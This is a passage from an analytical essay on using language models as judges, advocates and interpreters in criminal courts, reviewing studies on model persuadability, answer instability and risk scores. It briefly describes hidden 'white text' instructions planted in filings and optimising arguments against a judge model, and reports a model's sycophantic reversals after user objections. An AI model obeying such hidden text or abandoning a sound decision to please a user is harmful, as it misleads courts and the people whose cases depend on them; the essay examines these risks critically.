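Every judge set-up was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of trials on average across all pairs, and the strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of trials against the weakest. Some of the models seem to have been far too easily persuaded.

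### Independent judges and confused ones

A low figure is not always good. The model may have reached its own decision and kept to it, but it may also be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one and be choosing almost at random. Two further tests help separate these explanations. In one, Suttle and Lillis repeated trials with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. In the other, a model decided a case without any arguments, then decided it again after reading one argument for the side it had rejected.

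| Judge model | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Winner changed when order was reversed | Winner changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 Nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(The first three rows show the versions that reasoned more. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns.)

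The columns after the first suggest that GPT-5 Nano was the most confused judge, although the first column makes it look the most independent. Reversing the order changed its decision 58% of the time, slightly more often than a coin toss would, and it usually gave up its own view after hearing only the other side. The models in the first three rows rarely did so, which suggests that they had formed a view.

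Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments substantially affects results. Their evidence is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but less so for Gemini. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time. Two runs of the same case could therefore disagree up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of the time by chance, which is more than the 11% in the table. The same calculation for Claude gives 6%, well below its 18%. A court could guard against order effects and random variation by running every case in both orders and sending it to a human judge if the answers differed.

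Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a weakness that the table does not show. When the prompt included its earlier decision, followed by a user's argument against it, the model reversed the decision 55% of the time, compared with 11% when the prompt included only the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users, which models pick up when developers train them to be helpful. Human judges sometimes announce a provisional view and invite the lawyers to respond. If a court used this model in the same way, whoever objected to the provisional view would have a large and undeserved advantage.

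### Substance and style

An advocate helps a judge decide well by finding a precedent she has overlooked, but may also win by making a familiar point more elegantly, which needn't improve the decision. To find out which kind of advocacy the models responded to, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments lawyers had made in the real case.

Two copies of the same advocate then competed against each other, one with the summary and one without. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight such contests, with win rates from 51% to 68%. If the summary had been useless, the chance of eight wins out of eight would have been 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256, so substance did have some effect. But when all four advocates had the summary, the gap between strong and weak ones hardly shrank. Much of that gap probably came from how they selected, organised and phrased their points.

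Some of the models' preferences are hard to defend. The four Qwen set-ups tended to favour the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side that made fewer. Every judge model received the same arguments, so their merits cannot explain this difference.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected from guessing. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the judge models did. Neither rated GPT-4o the worst, although the judge models consistently ranked it the least persuasive. The models may have been responding to something the graduates did not value, but the graduates agreed too little to be a good standard for assessing the models.

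The experiment covered only appeals on which judges had split. On an easy question, a good model should reach the right answer however well the wrong side argues. The robber's case contains both hard and easy questions, since the meaning of "firearm" is open to argument but the date of his guilty plea is not.

### How much the lawyer matters in human courts

Nobody has yet shown that human judges are harder to sway than machines. Suttle (2026) says in *Judge Dread?* that finding out would require experiments on judges themselves. But there is good evidence that results in human courts depend heavily on who defends the accused.

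Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied 3,157 people who were charged with murder in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005 and could not afford a lawyer. The court assigned every fifth defendant to the city's public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. Because a clerk counted down a list to make this split, the two groups should have been much alike.

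Many defendants changed lawyers after the initial assignment, which complicates the comparison. By the formal arraignment, when the court reads out the charges, 59% of defendants first assigned a public defender had one, as did 15.5% of those first assigned an appointed lawyer. The initial assignment therefore changed the type of lawyer for only about 44% of defendants. Of those first assigned an appointed lawyer, 26.2% received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those first assigned a public defender, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives an estimated reduction of about 15 points for defendants who actually had a public defender. The table shows the estimates after Anderson and Heaton adjusted for differences such as age and criminal record.

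| Outcome | Defendants first assigned appointed lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | No significant difference |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower (a 19% reduction) |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower (a 62% reduction) |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter (a 24% reduction) |

The murder result is the least secure because it was not statistically significant before the adjustments. The effect on life sentences was large with or without them.

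Public defenders earned a salary, worked in pairs and had investigators to help them. An appointed lawyer was paid a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, and then up to $400 for each further day in court, so spending an extra week looking for witnesses earned the lawyer nothing more. Public defenders' clients were also 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton suggest that they often pleaded to lesser charges to avoid a murder conviction and a life sentence.

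These figures show that outcomes in human courts depend heavily on the lawyer, but they don't measure how easily judges are persuaded. A lawyer can help her client before trial by finding a witness or negotiating a good plea, so a machine judge that ignored eloquence would probably have left much of Philadelphia's gap in place. The city also paid its appointed lawyers exceptionally badly. In the federal courts, where appointed lawyers earned an hourly wage, an earlier study found that public defenders reduced sentences by a more modest 16%.

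### The trial of Henry Justus

On 24 October 2025, the University of North Carolina held a mock robbery trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), the defendant was Henry Justus, a fictional 17-year-old who was one of the few Black students at his school. Victor Fehler, a white student, testified that Justus had stood behind him with a menacing stare while someone else demanded his money. Fehler said he would have had a chance to run away without Justus there. Justus said he had known nothing about the robbery.

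Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script, and a librarian fed the chatbots a live transcript. At first, ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was undecided. The chatbots deliberated for nearly 13 minutes, according to Cade's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*, and all three then voted to acquit. They agreed that Justus's presence did not prove that he had meant to help.

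Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed and presided over the trial, based it on a case in which he had defended a boy. The judge in the real case quickly convicted the boy, and an appeal court upheld the decision.

One staged trial can't show that the chatbots avoided a prejudice that had misled the judge, or that they missed a threat that anyone in that corridor would have felt. Nobody has independent proof of what the real boy intended. The chatbots read what students said in 2025, in a case written by the boy's own lawyer, while the judge heard the original witnesses. Another human judge might have acquitted Justus after watching the students, and the same chatbots might have convicted him on a second run.

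The trial shows that chatbots can follow live testimony through a transcript, apply a burden of proof and give reasons that address both lawyers' main points. ChatGPT's change of position is harder to interpret. In a much larger experiment with simulated jurors, Wu found that models tended to keep their early judgments. ChatGPT may have responded to a better argument, or to the fact that neither of the other jurors was ready to convict. Researchers could test this by running the saved transcript hundreds of times, sometimes leaving out a closing speech and sometimes changing the order in which the jurors speak.

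At a panel held after the trial, the philosopher Matthew Kotzen pointed out that chatbots had called themselves undecided while reporting confidence of around 0.55. If that meant a 55% chance of guilt, they should have voted to acquit, because 55% is far below proof beyond reasonable doubt. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel, doubted that a chatbot would ever ask why the case was a criminal matter at all. Human jurors sometimes do ask this, and they can acquit a defendant even when the evidence shows guilt.

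The student prosecutor, Annabelle Rice, said she had found herself watching her tone and body language. Neither could have affected the jury, which received only her words.

### Rehearsing with the judge

Lawyers have always tried to learn what a particular judge responds to. Neal Katyal, who argued successfully against President Trump's tariffs before the US Supreme Court in November 2025, did so with a custom AI system. Law360's *Shhh, What AI?* reports that he trained it on every question the justices had asked in 25 years and everything they had written. He said it predicted several of their questions. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) had a model write questions for a federal appeal court. When they showed one of these and a real question to an audience at a judicial conference, people disagreed about which was real.

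Katyal could practise only with an imitation of the justices. If a language model decided cases, a lawyer with access to the same model could practise with the judge itself. The robber's lawyer might write 200 versions of the argument about the firing pin, run each one 50 times and file the version that won most often. That version might win because it is the clearest, or because it contains a phrase that sways the model for no legal reason, and the lawyer would not need to know which. A human judge would not listen to 10,000 rehearsals, so her quirks are much harder to exploit.

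Another, cruder method is "white text", instructions that a computer can read but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales about it. A lawyer could also misstate the law. When Ho and Martin gave a model acting as an advocate a question containing an invented holding, it accepted the holding and reasoned from it. A model acting as a judge might do the same if the other side failed to object.

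A court could strip hidden text from documents, check every citation, and have a separate program rewrite both sides' arguments in the same plain style before the judge model read them. It could also keep its exact model private, but that would prevent the robber's lawyer from testing whether the apology, or something improper, had changed the sentence. As a compromise, the court could give lawyers access only after the decision, so that they could use their test results in an appeal. Prosecutors would still benefit more than most defendants, because they are in court every day and could apply what they learned to the next case.

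Legal systems also rely on different people to find such faults. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, argue that common-law courts test an AI system's reliability through contests between the parties, while Chinese courts rely on central oversight. A defendant with a skilled lawyer may do well under the first approach, but one who represents himself would have to find a flaw in the judge model on his own, so he has more to gain from an official body that tests it for everyone.

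### Rich and poor defendants

AI advocates could help most where people have no advocate, as at many parole hearings. Even a mediocre program could organise a prisoner's record and answer the board's likely objections. AI could also help lawyers who can't afford elaborate rehearsals. Xiao Wang, who directs a Supreme Court clinic at the University of Virginia, told Law360 that a language model could "level the playing field" for them.

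AI may produce high-quality legal arguments. Ho and Martin had a model answer the questions that judges had asked in a case about TikTok. On one difficult precedent, its first answer contained arguments that the government's lawyer had reached only after the judge pressed him. But Ho and Martin also cite a database of more than 1,800 court decisions worldwide that discuss alleged or proven AI fabrications, such as cases that do not exist. A prosecutor's office can pay someone to catch such errors, but the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary notes that chatbots may be the only help some litigants get, and that these people rarely have the skills to check what a chatbot tells them.

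Suttle fears that persuadable judge models will favour whoever can afford the best advocate, human or AI. In his experiment, the largest gap in advocates' performance was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, which the same company released about eighteen months apart. A defendant relying on an old free model could therefore be at a serious disadvantage against a prosecutor with the latest one, even though the old model would help him argue far better than he could alone. Thousands of rehearsals would also cost money.

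So AI would probably improve the worst advocacy without necessarily closing the gap. A court could do more to narrow the gap than it can with human lawyers, by giving both sides the same advocate model and the same number of rehearsals. Philadelphia, for example, could not give every murder defendant the same two public defenders. But equal access to a model would not provide investigators, and preparation was much of what made those defenders effective. If the robber had a former employer who would speak well of him, somebody would still have to find that employer and persuade him to come to court.

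## Can a machine interpret criminal law?

After the lawyers argue about the firing pin, somebody has to decide whether the robber's pistol was a "firearm". Neither side disputes any fact about the pistol, so the answer depends on what the word means in the statute that adds the five years.

### Words, standards and facts

The usual starting point is an example from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles and roller skates are. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. In the penumbra, the judge can't decide from the word alone and has to rely on something else.

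The considerations a judge brings to a rule can change the result. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, point out that if a dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of carrying something, a rule against vehicles would ban a baby stroller. But few people would call a stroller a vehicle in this context, and a judge who considered what harm the rule was meant to prevent would probably allow it. Similarly, a loaded pistol is clearly a "firearm" and a banana in a coat pocket clearly isn't, but the robber's pistol is somewhere in between.

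Legislatures also use vague language on purpose. They can write a rule that fixes the result in advance, such as a speed limit, or a standard that leaves the result to judgment, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. If the cashier had hit the robber with a bottle, her defence would probably depend on whether she used reasonable force, and a judge cannot use a dictionary to work out how much force is reasonable for a frightened person.

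The facts also need some interpretation. "He pointed a gun at her" and "he held up a piece of metal that could not fire" are both true of the robber, and each makes a different legal answer look natural.

If a criminal statute is still ambiguous after a court has tried the usual methods of interpretation, the court should choose the reading that favours the accused, because nobody should go to prison for something the law did not clearly forbid. American lawyers call this the rule of lenity, and they disagree about how much doubt there must be before it applies. A program that interpreted criminal law would therefore have to find the best reading and also recognise when no reading was clearly best.

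### What "physically restrained" means

Joseph Deleon's robbery was much like the invented one. He asked for cigarettes in a convenience store and, when the cashier opened the register, pointed a handgun at him. About a minute later he left with the cash and $40 worth of stamps, apparently without touching the cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines raised a robbery's offence level from 20 to 22 "if any person was physically restrained", and the trial judge applied the increase. Deleon got 135 months in prison, 84 of them for using the gun.

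In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama held that pointing a gun at a man physically restrains him. It relied on its earlier decisions, which had applied the sentence increase for physical restraint whenever a robber left the victim "no alternative but compliance", including in a case where the robber had only pretended to have a gun.

All three judges thought the earlier decisions were wrong, but they had no power to overrule them. Judge Robin Rosenbaum looked up "restrain" and "physically" separately and concluded that the restraint had to act on the body. At least five other federal appeal courts also required more than a pointed gun, while four did not. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with Rosenbaum, but he could find no good dictionary that defined the whole phrase. A phrase can mean something its separate words don't ("white noise" has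 nothing to do with colour), so he asked ChatGPT.

Newsom asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" It replied that the phrase means limiting someone's movement with physical force or a device, such as handcuffs or straps. Claude gave much the same answer. When he asked Claude again, the reply was shorter and had fewer examples, which alarmed him because a printed dictionary doesn't change within seconds. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, starting a new chat every time. The 30 answers differed in length, wording and examples, but they shared what he called a "common core", which was that restraint needed tangible force, through bodily contact or an object.

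Newsom came to find the variation reassuring. Chatbots choose their words partly at random by design, and people stopped in the street would also give slightly different answers based on the same idea. He concluded that models can help courts find ordinary meaning, especially of phrases, as long as judges consider carefully how to handle varying answers and keep using dictionaries and their other tools.

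The experiment is weaker evidence than he suggests. Ten answers from one model are more like ten answers from the same person than a survey of ten people. He also asked for a definition, not whether Deleon had restrained the cashier. A prosecutor could accept nearly all of the definitions and still argue that a gun is a "device" for keeping people where they are. One of Claude's answers included blocking someone's path. The most favorable answer for Deleon came from another OpenAI service, after a law clerk set the randomness to zero. It defined restraint as working through physical measures "rather than verbal commands or psychological tactics".

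A program that applied the guideline's ordinary meaning would have given Deleon a lower offence level, but this would have been wrong because the court's earlier decisions were binding. To interpret the guideline correctly in that court, a program would have to identify the binding decisions and follow even the bad ones.

### A rule, a standard and a car accident

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on something close to this ability, though with a civil case about a car accident. A woman is badly injured while a friend is driving. Her pain, scarring and similar losses come to $750,000, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not. The friends both live in one of these states and the accident happens in the other, so a judge has to decide which state's law applies.

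The method depends on where the woman sues. Wyoming has a rule that the judge applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which the judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The original experiment's designers took this to mean the state where both friends lived.

The 61 federal judges each decided one of eight versions. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times, which makes 200 runs. These are the shares that matched the answer the designers considered correct, with an older model, GPT-4.1, for comparison:

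| Legal test | Judges | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100% | 0% |
| South Dakota's standard | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 32 of 61 (52%) | 100% | 50% |

Most lawyers would expect judges to follow a rule more closely than a standard, but only 13 judges received the rule, so the difference could be chance. The two tests also differ in content, since the rule favours the place of the accident and the standard favours the friends' home. This can make results misleading. GPT-4.1 chose the home state every time, so it appeared to apply the standard perfectly but was always wrong under the rule. A court that checked only whether its answers were consistent would have missed these errors.

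South Dakota's standard is the test that Posner and Saran consider loose enough to allow more than one answer. It lists several factors, including where the injury happened, so some judges who preferred the accident state were probably using the discretion the law gave them. But 14 of the 26 judges who gave the unexpected answer under the standard made a mistake. They wrote that the friends lived in different states, which was true by the time of the lawsuit because the driver had moved, but the legal question is where the friends lived when the accident happened.

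Some judges may also have wanted to avoid the cap. The judges chose the capped law 31% of the time, compared with 46% if they had followed the designers' answers. Two judges avoided the cap even under Wyoming's strict rule, both citing a public policy exception. The sample is too small to establish that judges dislike caps, though that would not be surprising.

Neither GPT-5 nor Google's Gemini 3 Pro made any of these mistakes. The older GPT-4o, which had stuck to precedent in the war-crimes appeal, misdated the friends' homes in 12 of its 21 wrong answers, so newer models seem to have overcome this weakness. I would be more impressed by the perfect score under the standard if the standard clearly had one right answer. If Posner and Saran are right that it allows two, GPT-5 gave the same one 100 times without indicating that the question was open. That may not matter much in a car accident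 case, but a criminal defendant's freedom might depend on the court noticing the doubt.

### The same question twenty times

Other models' answers to hard questions have varied a lot. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals on which the three judges had split two to one. They had a model reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They asked each of three other models 20 times who should win each case, with the randomness setting at zero.

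A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was given, although its randomness setting could not be lowered. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers in each pair differed only in the weight they gave to the same arguments, so both might have done well in Volokh's blind test of persuasiveness.

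Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who tossed a coin to settle a child custody dispute. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. Posner prefers a human to flip the coin in close cases, but he presumably does not mean a literal coin toss.

All these models are now old. The figures also slightly exaggerate the instability, because many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini produced only one or two stray answers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) adds that deciding who should win a whole case is a different task from deciding what a word means. But newer models are not perfectly stable on split appeals either, as Suttle and Lillis found with Gemini.

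A court could reduce the effect of chance by taking a majority vote. If a model finds that the broken pistol is a "firearm" in 70% of runs, a single run would go the other way 30% of the time, but a majority of 21 runs would do so less than 3% of the time. The robber's lawyer should object to the vote because it would discard her best evidence. If the model favours her client in three runs out of ten, she can argue that the statute is ambiguous and that he should have the benefit of the doubt.

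Her argument would be a good one if models were unstable on the questions that really are doubtful, but each model mostly seems to be unstable on different questions. All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 or so expected by chance. Ten of the 24 concerned criminal matters. One model's instability is therefore better evidence about that model than about the law, and its confidence may be no more informative. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes asking a model whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping", a question Newsom had faced in an earlier insurance case. The model answered with an unqualified yes to some prompts and the opposite to others. A criminal court would do better to ask several models for the strongest case on each side, and then have someone judge whether both were reasonable.

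### Who chooses the model and the question

Newsom suggested in the trampoline case that judges consult models about ordinary meaning. His supporters think this would leave less room for judges' own preferences, because a judge can pick whichever dictionary definition she likes, whereas a model is trained on billions of words of everyday language. Pruss and Allen reply that a judge who uses a model still has to choose the model, the wording of the question and the context to include.

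This objection is somewhat weaker for current models, at least on questions with a well-supported answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed in every version of the accident case, so a judge could not have obtained a different answer by switching between them. GPT-5's answers also did not change when Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment. On harder questions, a judge has more room to choose among the models' answers.

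Pruss and Allen's second objection is that the meaning of a legal word depends partly on values. This one doesn't weaken as models improve. Some researchers have asked models what share of the public would call a bicycle or an ambulance a vehicle, and the answers correlate well with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. But suppose a perfect model reported that 60% of people would call the broken pistol a firearm. Somebody would still have to decide whether 60% was enough to keep a man in prison for five more years. Under the rule of lenity, one could argue that 60% leaves enough doubt to decide in his favor.

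They also argue that letting a crowd determine the meaning of law is undemocratic, because a legislature passed the statute and the people whose writing ended up in a training set never voted on it. I find this less convincing in criminal law, where ordinary meaning also helps warn people what the law covers. If hardly anyone would describe pointing a gun as physically restraining someone, a robber could not have known that the guideline covered it. But this reply mainly helps defendants, since it gives a court a reason to read a statute narrowly and no comparable reason to read it broadly when the public uses a word loosely.

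Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, argue more generally that AI cannot remove moral and political choices from interpretation, and only moves them to another stage, such as choosing the system or writing the instructions. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment". They asked ChatGPT and Claude whether the Third Amendment, which bars quartering a "soldier" in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent, would stop a state governor from moving in. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor isn't a soldier, while Claude answered yes, because the amendment protects homes from the government.

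Coan and Surden then had both models decide two famous Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. With no instructions about method, the models followed precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. Both reached the opposite results when told to apply originalism, which reads the Constitution as people understood it when they adopted it. Both also changed their answers when given standard counterarguments.

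The last result is a fault that engineers can work on, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often abandoned an earlier decision when a user objected. The switch to originalism isn't a fault, because the model was following its instruction. A better model will follow the instruction more faithfully, which will give whoever writes it more power over the result. Progress has therefore strengthened Coan and Surden's claim on this point. They don't treat it as a reason to keep AI out of courts, since human judges make the same choices and often can't see their own motives.

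Judges who use a language model may still make the decision themselves. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a study of a Chinese court in which judges reached a decision first and then asked a language model to justify it. They also suspect that judges will consult models mostly in hard cases, where the answers are least reliable. They criticize the ordinary chat window because it shows only one confident reply out of the many the model might have given. Newsom had to open 30 chats by hand to see the variation. Software that displayed 30 answers side by side would be easy to build and would at least show a judge how much choice she was exercising when she relied on one of them.

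### Facts that somebody has already described

All these experiments gave the models facts that someone had already settled. GPT-5 received findings written by an earlier judge, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models received a three-paragraph summary. In a criminal case, much of the interpretation happens before the facts are settled. Contini and colleagues, drawing on their study of Italian magistrates, object that AI removes part of this interpretation.

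In *Deleon*, the trial judge described a cashier so "terrorized by the weapon" that he could remember nothing else, and found that the gun had held him to the spot. It would be equally true to say that two men stood on opposite sides of a counter for a minute and neither touched the other. Anyone who accepts the judge's description has nearly accepted that the cashier was restrained.

Contini and colleagues mention a Chinese system, tested by prosecutors in Shanghai, that learned from 17,000 cases to bring charges for the city's eight most common crimes. Its developers reported 97% accuracy. But the system worked from descriptions written by people, and whoever wrote "threatened her with a gun" instead of "showed her a broken pistol" had already made part of the decision about what to charge.

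Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that their three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, but with the real courts on only 46% to 54%. One explanation they offer is that the models had similar training. Another is that the models read summaries that favoured one side, while the judges had seen the full record. If the second explanation is right, a program that summarised a court's files might also determine the outcome of some cases.

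Current models can read the whole file, so they need not rely on a summary. They could also draft the facts once as the prosecutor would put them and once as the defence would, which few judges have time to do. That answers part of the Italian objection. The rest concerns evidence that nobody has collected yet. A prosecutor who wonders whether the pistol ever worked can send it to a laboratory, but if she doesn't wonder, the file will describe it as a gun without recording whether it worked. A program might well recommend the test, but none of these experiments gave one the chance to do so.

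### The formalist reply

Formalists can accept most of this and still prefer the machine. Kieffaber (2026) describes Newsom's opinion in the trampoline case as law's "Deep Blue" moment, after the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. For a formalist, it is enough if a program follows statutes and binding decisions more reliably than judges do, even if law is not like chess. GPT-5 did so in the accident case.

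A formalist would reply to Coan and Surden that the timing of the judgment matters a great deal. If a legislature publicly chose the model and its instructions, it would be deciding how to read statutes before anyone knew which defendants would benefit. A judge who decides what "firearm" means during a robbery case already knows the defendant, and may be swayed by whether she likes him. There is a special reason to prefer the earlier decision in criminal law, which generally forbids punishing people under laws made after the act.

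Realists answer that judges improve the law by bending it. Posner and Saran worry that error-free formalism would lose the human discretion that "smooths away the sharper edges of the law". The cap on damages is a good example for them. The Kansas Supreme Court struck it down in 2019, after the experiment, for violating the right to a jury trial, so judges who had avoided the cap could claim to have seen the injustice early.

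But the Kansas court gave its reasons openly and changed the law for everybody, while avoiding the cap by getting the driver's address wrong helps one plaintiff and leaves the law unchanged. The judges in *Deleon* also behaved as formalists would wish. They applied a precedent they thought mistaken, which left Deleon with the two extra levels, but they explained their objection and asked the full court to reconsider the precedent. A program could do all of that except persuade colleagues with the power to change the law, and a legal system could keep human judges on its highest courts for that purpose.

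Formalism has much less to offer when the law calls for a moral judgment. A judge who asks whether the cashier used reasonable force is following the law, but has no further text to consult. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) examines whether models can predict what ordinary people consider reasonable. This would be useful because critics often accuse judges of relying on the intuitions of their own class. But ordinary people can be wrong. If most of them thought it reasonable to hit a young man harder because he was Black, an accurate model would predict that view, and a court should reject it. A formalist could ask the legislature to replace "reasonable force" with a rule, but it is hard to imagine one that would suit both this case and others like it.

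## Can anyone judge a person's future?

After a court has settled what "firearm" means, it still has to guess what the robber will do next. Bail, sentencing and parole all depend partly on that guess, and each tends to mix two questions. The first is how likely people like the robber are to commit another crime, which researchers can check against records. The second is whether this man has changed, or deserves a chance to show that he has. This second question is partly a forecast too, since a changed man is less likely to rob again, but it also concerns what the state owes a prisoner who has done what it asked of him.

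### How researchers check a risk score

Designers build a risk score from the records of people whom courts released in the past. They should then test it on different people, because a formula nearly always fits the cases it came from better than new ones.

Simple accuracy is a poor test. If only 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that predicts that nobody will is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer two other measures, calibration and AUC ("area under the curve"). A score is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk go on to reoffend, and likewise for every other level of risk. The AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended above a randomly chosen person who didn't, so a coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

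Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six instruments used before trial, including COMPAS and the PSA, which found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Given one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, these instruments rate the first as riskier about two times in three. In the larger studies of sentencing instruments, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Very few studies report calibration, although a judge who sees a risk of "35%" needs to know whether the outcome occurs in about 35% of such cases. Most studies also count rearrests or new convictions, which leave out unreported crimes and depend on how many police officers are looking for crime.

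Even a perfectly calibrated score leaves a judge with a hard choice. Suppose it rates 100 defendants as high-risk and correctly predicts that the police would rearrest 40 of them if the court released them all. A judge who detains all 100 prevents those 40 rearrests but also jails 60 people who would not have been rearrested. Whether 60 is too many depends largely on what the other 40 would have done. A judge who sees only a label may not consider that question at all. COMPAS calls scores of 8 to 10 "High", according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, but a judge can't tell from that word how many people in that band would not be rearrested.

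Nobody would find out who the 60 were. If a judge releases a man and he robs a shop, everyone knows she was wrong, but a man kept in jail cannot show that he would have obeyed the law if released.

### Bail in New York

The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to compare judges with a program. Researchers know what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. They can't assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like a released one with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the record. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

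Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way round it in New York, where the law made bail depend on a forecast and little else. Cases there reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The method works roughly like this, with invented numbers:

1. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and strict judges release 80 of a very similar 100.
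2. The program looks only at the 90 whom the lenient judges released, and picks the ten riskiest to jail.
3. The researchers compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released.

The researchers know how everyone in this comparison behaved. The method doesn't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much riskier those defendants were than their records suggested.

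In one simulation, the program cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges had. In another, it jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could make these gains while reducing racial disparities.

The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from every level of risk, not only the next most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. The robber, with a clean record and a frightening charge, may be the sort of defendant they would have misjudged.

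Even a program trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime, probably because it copied their general policy without their case-to-case variation. If the unrecorded things that judges notice had been very informative, a program without access to them should have done worse.

"Crime" in this study mostly meant failing to turn up in court, so the estimates are weaker evidence about robbery than they seem. The program was also better than what most courts have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later comparison in which the PSA made more mistakes than unaided judges and would have imposed cash bail too harshly. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York cases and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction errors. Letting the program make the decisions that judges got systematically wrong was a clear improvement, but whether it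 should make every decision depended on how one weighs crime against jail. I take the New York result as strong evidence that judges are inconsistent forecasters, but not as a reason to trust a particular scorecard before somebody has tested it.

### Amateurs against COMPAS

The best-known evidence on the other side is a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial product. If amateurs given five facts could predict almost as accurately, courts had little reason to buy COMPAS.

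Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy. Participants saw only the most useful facts, and after each guess they learned whether they had been right. A judge gets a thick file and may never hear what became of the defendant. The researchers therefore ran the experiment again with 645 people and four sets of cases, and told only some of the participants how they were doing. These are the shares of correct predictions for the two Florida sets:

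| Who predicted | Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | Rearrest for a violent crime (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who learned the result after each guess | 64% | 83% |
| People who did not | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own simple model | 68% | 89% |
| Anyone who guessed "no" every time | 52% | 89% |

The first column almost exactly matches Dressel and Farid's finding. In the second, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS because they expected much more violence than there was, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare it was. But the last row shows that COMPAS did no better than predicting "no" for every defendant, which would also have been right 89% of the time.

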